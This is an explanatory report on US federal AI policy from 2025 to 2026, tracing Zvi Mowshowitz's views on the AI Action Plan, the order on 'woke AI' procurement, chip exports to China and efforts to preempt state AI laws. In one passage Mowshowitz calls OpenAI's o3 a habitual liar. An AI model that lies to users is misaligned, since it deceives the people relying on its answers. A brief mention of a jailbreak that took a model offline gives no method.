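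The omissions that bothered Mowshowitz most were solar power and skilled immigration. The plan proposed connecting more power plants to the grid and supported nuclear and advanced geothermal energy, but it left out solar and batteries, which he thought the country would depend on for some time. It recommended training Americans to build data centres but did not propose admitting more skilled foreigners. He knew of few such training programmes that had worked. A commentary in Just Security called the gap on immigration serious and noted that three-quarters of Meta's new superintelligence team were first-generation immigrants. Mowshowitz did not blame the plan's writers, who had no power over immigration or energy policy.

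The plan also never mentions superintelligence, the risk of losing control of AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Mowshowitz believed the people who wrote it were trying to prepare for AGI as well as they could without saying so. The research and testing provisions fit that reading, but they would also make sense to someone who only wanted reliable software. The plan's approach to international bodies is harder to reconcile with it, because the plan tells American diplomats to promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence but does not mention safety. Mowshowitz objected that although a country in a race might well put innovation first at home, the whole point of international standards is to prevent a race to the bottom.

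### State laws and "woke AI"

One of Mowshowitz's two worries about the plan's contents was that federal agencies would use their funding to punish states for regulating AI. The plan told agencies to consider a state's "regulatory climate" and to keep AI funding away from states with "burdensome" rules, while respecting states' right to pass "prudent laws". He would be pleased if officials used this against bills on algorithmic discrimination or obstacles to building data centres, but alarmed if they used it against New York's RAISE Act, which would require large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. He feared the latter because of Trump's call at the launch for one federal standard and a recent attempt in Congress to stop states enforcing any AI laws.

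His other worry was political bias. The plan recommended that the government buy language models only from developers who keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Mowshowitz feared that the White House would impose its own idea of neutrality, much as he thought the Biden administration had done from the other side. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, made him a lot less worried. It applies only to what the government buys, and it sets two principles:

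- **Truth-seeking:** a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** a model must be nonpartisan and must not slant its answers towards "dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

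Mowshowitz doubted that the White House had thought neutrality through. He thought most models lean centre-left because they learn from the same internet and the same reality, so a developer who stopped interfering would get a centre-left model. He gave no evidence for this, and companies' choices in later training also affect a model's politics. But he thought developers could comply easily. The order lets them satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model) without disclosing the weights, and it allows exceptions for national security systems. He joked that the truthfulness principle was more likely to rule out OpenAI's o3, which he considered a habitual liar, than any "woke" model.

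He therefore wrote, "I do not expect this to result in any change in procurement". He added that if something did go wrong, it would be because Trump had issued another order or officials had clearly overreached. Congressional Democrats, however, thought the order meant developers had to "align with Trump's ideology or pay the price". Mowshowitz considered this fear reasonable and shared it more a week later, after reports that the head of the Federal Communications Commission would install a "bias monitor" at the broadcaster CBS.

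### How the procurement forecast held up

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a speech that the days of "equitable AI" at the Pentagon were over. Tech Policy Press' *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* connected the speech to the order on woke AI. Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon barred the military from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. In February Hegseth demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if Anthropic refused, or to label the company a "supply chain risk", a term normally reserved for firms from hostile countries.

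Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic and the Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon should keep its contract with Anthropic as it was or cancel it amicably. Officials said they had no intention of doing either of the things the contract prohibited, so he thought keeping those limits wouldn't interfere with their plans and would reassure the public. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Action Plan, agreed with the Pentagon that private companies shouldn't decide how the military uses technology. But he too wanted the Pentagon simply to cancel the contract, and he called its threats "the strictest regulations of AI being considered by any government on Earth".

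Mowshowitz thought the Pentagon had probably dropped the idea of a supply chain label for Anthropic, but it applied the label within days. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company but gave his own department six months to stop using Claude, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing, removed Anthropic from its contract programmes, the law firm Venable reported in *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026).

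This changed procurement, but it is weak evidence against his forecast. The dispute was about surveillance and weapons, not bias, and the order on woke AI had allowed exceptions for national security.

The GSA's March 2026 draft clause is a better test because it covered civilian purchases. The law firm Burr & Forman, in *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, considered it the most comprehensive attempt so far to define what federal contractors must do when they use AI. The clause would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI for "any lawful" purpose, according to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use-Rights Requirements* (2026). The government would also have owned the data it put in and any custom work on a model, according to Nextgov's *Trade and industry groups warn of risks* (2026).

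Mowshowitz attacked the draft in *AI #160*. He wrote that it contained ideological terms and would let officials run any test they liked for political bias, find a contractor in violation without explaining why, and forbid a model's safety refusals. He did not see how a contractor that only provided access to ChatGPT could comply, since it doesn't control how ChatGPT behaves. He expected the rules to leave the government with few options besides Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI.

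He drew on Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, whose criticism was more measured. In *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (2026), she wrote that the government's habit of adopting AI first and governing it later dates back to the Action Plan. She agreed that federal buyers needed more transparency, better testing rights and easier ways to leave a supplier, but objected that the draft clause combined those protections with what she called "politically derived performance conditions".

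This clause, though only a draft, makes his forecast look poor. He had expected developers to publish a few documents and carry on as before. Eight months later, officials were proposing to test models for bias and punish contractors whose models failed. He had named overreach as one way this could happen, which counts in his favour, but that caveat covers almost every way the forecast could have failed. He had given more weight to the order's mild wording than to who would be applying it.

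### Why both camps liked the plan

In the summer of 2025, almost everyone Mowshowitz followed was pleased with the plan. Anthropic said it was encouraged, and so was "Beff Jezos", the online persona of a prominent advocate of building AI as fast as possible. Mowshowitz gave three reasons for the broad approval.

Mowshowitz thought people worried about AI judged a policy mainly by its consequences, while many of the unworried judged it by its tone. The plan had sensible measures for the first group and defiant language for the second. The two camps agreed on most of the next steps, partly because the worried had lowered their hopes so far. Both wanted more chips and electricity, wider use of AI, more capable agencies and strong export controls. Mowshowitz argued that safety did not yet conflict with speed, because nobody can deploy a system they can't trust, so even someone who feared only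 losing the race should want to spend far more on testing. He also found it refreshing that competent people had written the plan.

When Mowshowitz called the plan "pretty good", he was comparing it, with lowered hopes, to what this administration might otherwise have produced. He still thought it would not put humanity on a path to survive. Readers who took the phrase at face value could easily miss the comparison.

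### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the plan was close to the worst piece of policy work he had ever seen. He read it as a call to mobilise the whole economy for a race that could kill everyone, and he would have much preferred another vague order like Biden's. He compared himself to an analyst who had spent his career trying to prevent nuclear war and then saw his colleagues applaud a plan to triple the arsenal because it included a little money for iodine tablets.

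Habryka also challenged Mowshowitz's method. Since the plan had no legal force and most of its proposals were vague, he argued that the rhetoric was its real substance, because officials would use it to interpret the vague parts. In his view, they could easily drop proposals that clashed with the plan's spirit and add others that fit it.

The two men also disagreed about the proposals. Mowshowitz wanted a much bigger push to make advanced chips in America. Habryka thought this was the worst idea in the plan, because he saw the world's dependence on a few chip factories as the best leverage for any future agreement to slow AI down. He liked the provisions on control research and on responding to AI incidents, but considered them minor. Mowshowitz had asked which measures would help given that the race was happening, a premise Habryka did not accept.

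Mowshowitz replied that the rhetoric was terrible but milder than he had expected, and that it had not made a treaty any less likely than the week before. Given who had to approve the plan, he found it hard to imagine a better one. Habryka answered that "good plan" does not normally mean a terrible plan that is less destructive than its authors' other options.

After a conversation with Habryka, Mowshowitz accepted in *AI #127* that he should have emphasized more how bad the rhetoric was. In *The Week in AI Governance*, he wrote that officials might mistake praise of the proposals for praise of the whole approach. He now thought that talk of a race would push China to go faster and make cooperation harder. This was a real change from his first reply, but he still thought the proposals were about as good as anyone could have hoped for.

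Another reader told him not to make even this correction. The reader argued that many people already commented on whether Trump was good or bad, while few could explain what agencies had to do under the plan and how they might do it well. The reader added that people worried about AI had almost no influence in this White House, so any concession to safety was remarkable, and partisan criticism would put it at risk. Mowshowitz published his criticism of the rhetoric anyway, though he continued to go through the proposals one by one.

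### Chip sales to China

The chip provisions test Habryka's claim that the plan's spirit would matter more than its details. Days before the plan appeared, the administration had let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China, three months after banning it. CSET reported that the H20 was weaker than Nvidia's H100 for training models but 20 per cent faster at running them. When Kratsios then said the export rules were fine and only enforcement was lacking, Mowshowitz asked why the government kept waiving the rules.

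In December 2025 the administration went further and relaxed its controls on the more powerful H200, as the think tank CSIS described in *Export Controls*. A rule issued the next month effectively imposed a 25 per cent fee on the sales and capped exports of each chip at half its US sales. The think tank CNAS (2026) calculated that China could buy the equivalent of almost 900,000 H200s under that cap.

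Mowshowitz opposed the H200 sales as strongly as he had opposed the H20 sales. In *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*, he wrote that computing power was America's greatest advantage in AI and that the government was about to sell much of it for "30 pieces of silver". For a while he thought the United States had escaped the consequences, because Beijing was discouraging companies from ordering the chips. In March 2026 he reported that Nvidia was again making them for China, using factory capacity that could have gone to Western customers.

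The sales did not lead Mowshowitz to reject the export provisions he had praised, and he still wanted tighter controls and better enforcement. But catching smugglers achieves much less if China can buy similar chips legally, and he had noticed in 2025 that the plan largely avoided the question of which chips to sell. On this subject, at least, Habryka's prediction was more accurate than his. The administration pursued exports, which suited the plan's talk of market share, at the expense of the controls Mowshowitz had applauded.

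## Federal attempts to block state AI laws

Three weeks before the Action Plan told agencies to weigh a state's "regulatory climate", the Senate rejected a much stronger measure against state AI laws. That measure was the first of four federal attempts in about a year to preempt state laws, meaning to override them with federal law. Mowshowitz does not object to preemption itself, and he agrees that most rules for frontier models should be national. His complaint about the first three attempts was that the federal government wanted to remove the states' rules without writing its own.

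### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on states and local governments enforcing laws aimed at AI, including existing ones. The Senate can pass a budget bill by simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need, but its Byrd rule lets members strike provisions that have little to do with the budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore made the moratorium a condition for states to receive a share of $500 million in new broadband funds. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, later blamed the proposal's failure partly on this workaround and on vague wording that covered more than Cruz's team publicly claimed.

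The moratorium survived the Byrd rule, which surprised many people. On 29 June Cruz agreed a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. It cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws, including those protecting children online, unless they placed too great a burden on AI companies. Mowshowitz expected companies to use that condition to sue over the exempted laws. He saw the shorter term as the one improvement, because the ban was more likely to expire "before our fate is sealed". Blackburn soon backed out, saying that Congress could not block states from protecting their citizens until it had passed its own laws on privacy and children's safety. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

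The real margin was narrow, though the tally makes the result look like a rout. Republicans held 53 seats, and one reporter counted three likely Republican opponents when the deal fell apart. With all 47 Democrats, that would have made 50 votes, one short of the majority needed to strike the clause. Mowshowitz at first read the result as a rout, but he changed the ending of his post after seeing an explanation from Neil Chilson, the critic of Biden's order. According to Chilson, Republican leaders knew they had lost and arranged a unanimous vote to reunite their party before the final budget vote. Only Thom Tillis, who had hardly been involved, voted the other way. In *AI #123* (2025), Mowshowitz concluded that support for the clause did collapse once opponents passed 50 votes, and that the leadership then sought all 100 to disguise the collapse.

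Mowshowitz thought Blackburn worried about the wrong dangers but had the logic right: "If you can't do the job, you shouldn't stop others from doing it." He also argued that Congress didn't need to ban state laws in advance. The moratorium would have cancelled existing state laws, so Congress could clearly override a bad one after it passed. It could wait for a law to cause trouble, or preempt each type of law once it had a federal replacement ready.

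In *AI #143* (2025), Mowshowitz pointed out that the familiar argument against regulating AI too early also applies to preempting state laws too early. He thought Congress could safely wait because it can undo state laws later, whereas people may get no second chance after building AI more capable than themselves.

The argument relies on Congress acting when it needs to, but Mowshowitz calls Congress paralysed. A legislature that can't agree on a national standard might also fail to stop a harmful state law in time. One of his readers added that any significant state rule becomes a national one in practice, because AI companies serve the whole country over the internet. Still, overriding one visibly harmful law would probably attract less opposition than banning nearly all state AI laws.

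The decisive opposition came from Republicans who distrusted big technology companies and cared about children, privacy, copyright and bias against conservatives. Hardly anyone apart from the podcaster Joe Rogan mentioned extinction. Mowshowitz thought leaving it out was fine when fighting a terrible bill, because opponents can use every sound objection and need to win over only a few votes. He thought passing a good bill takes a different coalition and requires advocates to give their real reasons for wanting it.

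A reader asked why the episode should teach anyone to be candid. The reader thought the obvious lesson was to fill a bill with things other people want, or to make whatever arguments work. Mowshowitz had already accepted the first and more honest of these tactics, since he advised addressing other people's narrower concerns. But the vote provides no evidence for his advice to be candid, because nobody was trying to pass a safety bill. He took that advice from Nate Soares, who argues that officials respond better when people say plainly, and without embarrassment, how dangerous they think AI is.

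### The state laws at stake

In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order. These developers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and the largest must also publish a safety framework. The law also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed that December, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both laws require companies to disclose information but do not limit what they may build. After Trump cancelled Biden's reporting rule, the part of the order Mowshowitz valued most, these laws were the closest thing to it in American law.

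Supporters of preemption talked more about the number of state bills than about these two laws. In March 2026 Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute put the total at more than 1,600, with "no end in sight to this madness". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that state legislatures introduce about 125,000 bills a year on all subjects. AI's share is therefore

1,600 ÷ 125,000 = 0.0128, or about 1 per cent.

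Most of those bills go nowhere. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher whom Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #123*, looked into an earlier claim of "1,000+" bills. Roughly 40 per cent did not seem to be about AI at all, and about 90 per cent of the rest placed no specific requirements on developers. He would have been surprised if more than 40 a year mattered for frontier development. About 80 per cent of state bills never become law, which leaves

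40 × 0.2 = 8 laws a year.

Mowshowitz conceded that eight bills could add up to something, and that even one "can be a big something". The percentages show that the headline number is misleading, but they don't measure the burden, since a single California law binds every leading developer. He also disliked several state measures. He called Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination "quite terrible", and cited an Illinois ban on therapy chatbots as an example of the stupid things states might do.

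### The executive order of December 2025

Cruz said in September that his idea was "not at all dead". In November Trump and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, backed a plan to put a version of it in the annual defence bill. Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI* reported that the plan lacked support in the Senate and among the leaders of both parties who were drafting the bill. Prominent Republican governors also opposed it, and Ron DeSantis of Florida called it "a subsidy to Big Tech". The White House then turned to an executive order, a draft of which leaked.

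Trump signed the order on 11 December, as Arroyo (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, reported. A president cannot cancel a state law by decree, so the order relied on lawsuits and money. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, it had three main parts:

- **Litigation:** the attorney general would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they interfere with commerce between states.
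- **A list of laws:** the Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws and those the task force should challenge.
- **Funding:** agencies would look for ways to attach conditions to grants for states with such laws. The broadband programme was again the main target.

Mowshowitz went through the leaked draft section by section in *AI #143*. He thought the lawsuits were hostile but "fair play", since courts would at least settle the question, and he expected the states to win. The draft suggested that requiring a company to disclose information about its AI might violate the company's right to free speech, but he doubted any court would apply this argument to safety plans. He objected much more strongly to the funding conditions. He argued that if the White House thought a law was unconstitutional, it should sue the state rather than withhold money Congress had already allocated.

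Mowshowitz found one section of the draft, on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard, helpful in principle. But the draft gave the job to the head of the Federal Communications Commission and David Sacks, and he didn't think anyone who wanted a meaningful standard would choose them. The draft also criticised SB 53, even though Mowshowitz noted that Sacks had earlier called it an acceptable basis for a federal framework.

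Sacks announced the order a few days before Trump signed it. He promised to protect the "4 Cs" of child safety, communities, creators and freedom from censorship, none of which covers catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz replied in *AI #146* (2025), "Their offer is nothing." He predicted that the order would not curtail state laws. Lawyers he had consulted thought its constitutional arguments were extremely weak, and a similar order against state climate laws seemed to have had no effect. He believed the White House mainly wanted to save face after Congress had turned it down again.

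Others thought the order could work without winning in court. Chilson, in *Raising the Cost of Bad AI Laws* (2025), presented it as a way to slow the flood of state legislation without overreaching. Anton Leicht, a policy analyst, suggested that it might force a bargain. He argued that opponents of preemption had good reason to wait for a friendlier Congress while states kept passing laws, and that a credible threat to those laws would give them a reason to negotiate. Mowshowitz thought that making such a threat without an offer would ruin the chances of a deal.

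His prediction about the state laws has held up. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York has opened registration for developers, and in July Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Even supporters of preemption looked back to Congress. Jung (2026), of the think tank TechFreedom, wrote in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption would take a compromise between the parties, even with all three branches of the federal government involved. The privacy group EPIC has fought each federal move since the order, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

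### The White House framework of March 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a four-page outline of the law it wanted Congress to pass. In *The Federal AI Policy Framework* (2026), Mowshowitz called it an improvement because the administration now accepted that preemption required an act of Congress, and that a few child safety rules would not be enough to get one passed. But he could not support even a strong version of the proposal, because it would override state laws "in the most important places" and replace them with "essentially nothing".

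The outline has seven parts, and he found something to like in most of the first six. He was happiest with the part on free speech, under which Congress would stop the federal government from coercing AI companies to change content for partisan reasons and let Americans seek redress when agencies tried. He called this "Great, even", though he added that the executive branch was engaged in exactly that kind of coercion at the time.

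The concrete proposal on child safety was "age assurance" on AI services that minors were likely to use. Mowshowitz could accept it if it meant software that estimates a user's age, with an exemption for small platforms. He also welcomed faster permits for data centres and a clause on giving national security agencies enough expertise to understand frontier models, though he did not expect them to use it to deal seriously with the most important risks. He was puzzled that the outline left copyright disputes to the courts when Congress could clarify the law, and guessed that the White House feared what Congress would decide.

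His main objection began with the fifth part, on innovation. The White House wanted existing regulators to oversee AI sector by sector, with no new federal body to make rules for it. A medical regulator can judge a diagnostic tool, but Mowshowitz argued that no sectoral regulator can deal with superintelligence. The outline also proposed no transparency requirement.

The seventh part was the preemption clause. States could keep their general laws (on fraud and consumer protection, for instance), their zoning powers and their rules for their own use of AI. They would lose three other powers:

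- **Regulating AI development.** The White House considered this a matter for the whole nation. Mowshowitz answered that the framework did not regulate development at all. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would have gone, with nothing in their place.
- **Unduly burdening the use of AI for things that are legal without it.** He hoped this would stop states requiring professional licences for AI. But he thought it ignored activities that are harmless at a small scale and harmful when AI makes them cheap.
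- **Penalising developers for other people's crimes.** He understood this to free a developer from responsibility however negligent it had been.

He may have overstated the last point. The outline preserved generally applicable laws, which could include ordinary negligence claims, and its four pages leave the boundary unclear. The first bullet is harder to dispute, because the outline proposed no federal requirement to publish a safety plan or report an incident. He wrote that he could see himself accepting a well-written bill if it exempted state laws on frontier risks.

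Several people Mowshowitz often agrees with were more favourable to the framework. Dean Ball supported it and singled out the same section on free speech. Samuel Hammond, like Mowshowitz, considered it a large improvement on a rival bill from Blackburn. Chilson called it a "serious framework" and praised all seven parts.

### Narrow preemption and the case for a broad one

The week after the framework came out, Mowshowitz endorsed a proposal by the policy analyst Nat Purser to preempt state law only on questions Congress has deliberately decided. Under this approach, Congress could reasonably bar duplicate state laws on intimate images, including deepfakes, because it had already passed the Take It Down Act on that subject. If it wanted to remove state transparency laws, it should pass a federal one or argue specifically that none was needed. Deciding to have no rule would also count, and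 Mowshowitz would welcome a decision against occupational licensing for AI.

The research group LawAI drew on history to reach a similar position. It argued that Congress and the states should divide authority over AI gradually, over years, with Congress reacting to state laws and preempting fairly narrow categories of them.

Advocates of broader preemption argue first that delay is harmful. Thierer worries that companies will face dozens of conflicting rules before Congress sorts them out. Andrew Ng, who supported the 2025 moratorium, thought lawmakers were most likely to write bad rules while a technology was new and poorly understood, and he wanted to let that period pass. In *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, Chilson found it strange that anyone would ask whether Congress or the states should set the country's AI framework. He wrote that some people seemed content to let states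 make federal policy.

Ball came closest to answering Mowshowitz's complaint, because he offered something in return. His proposal in *Be It Enacted* relied on the common law, the rules that courts develop case by case, to compensate people for harms that had occurred. He suggested combining preemption with child safety rules and a duty on the largest companies to disclose new national security risks from their best models. Mowshowitz praised Ball for making a serious offer, but observed that no policymaker had shown interest in it.

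Even a deal like Ball's worried Mowshowitz. Once states could no longer act, he argued in *AI #143*, all the leverage would move to Washington and mostly to the president, who could ignore the new federal rules or enforce them selectively against companies he disliked. The rules therefore had to work without further legislation, and under officials who did not want to enforce them. If the rules included strong transparency duties and the government was willing to act on what it learned, he could see a case for a moratorium of perhaps two or three years, but he could not see himself accepting one of ten years.

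### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would require frontier developers to be open about their safety practices and report critical incidents. It would also protect whistleblowers and create a system of independent organisations to check companies' work. In return, it would preempt state laws on AI development for three years.

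The draft partly fits the conditions Mowshowitz had published seven months earlier, though this is the report's comparison and not his own verdict. Three years of preemption is at the upper end of what he could imagine accepting. The transparency duties are the kind he had asked for, and the audits go beyond what SB 53 requires. The draft fits less well with his preference for narrow preemption. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety anyone had proposed, but thought its preemption so sweeping that it would do more harm than good as written. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

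The draft also counts against Mowshowitz's fear that the December order would ruin the chances of a deal, since members of both parties had produced a serious proposal within six months. The order may have done little to bring this about. Bullock attributed the change of mood in Washington to Anthropic's Mythos model, and Chilson thought the White House's unpredictable blocking of model releases had made Congress more willing to bargain.

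On 23 July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its preemption looks closer to what Mowshowitz wanted. According to BillTrack50's summary, it would override state laws that place new duties on developers in the areas the bill covers, such as risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but states could still protect consumers and children. Licensed outside organisations would assess the largest developers.

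The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would give the government a way to act on what it learned, one of Mowshowitz's conditions. It would also give the executive branch more of the leverage he feared. Only weeks before the bill appeared, the Commerce Department had forced Claude Fable 5 offline over a minor jailbreak. Whether the bill met his conditions as a whole would depend heavily on how tightly it defined an imminent catastrophic risk.

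The House referred the bill to committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending there in September. By early December Congress had passed no broad preemption of state AI laws, and pending bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but think the new Congress could produce a federal standard. That would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.
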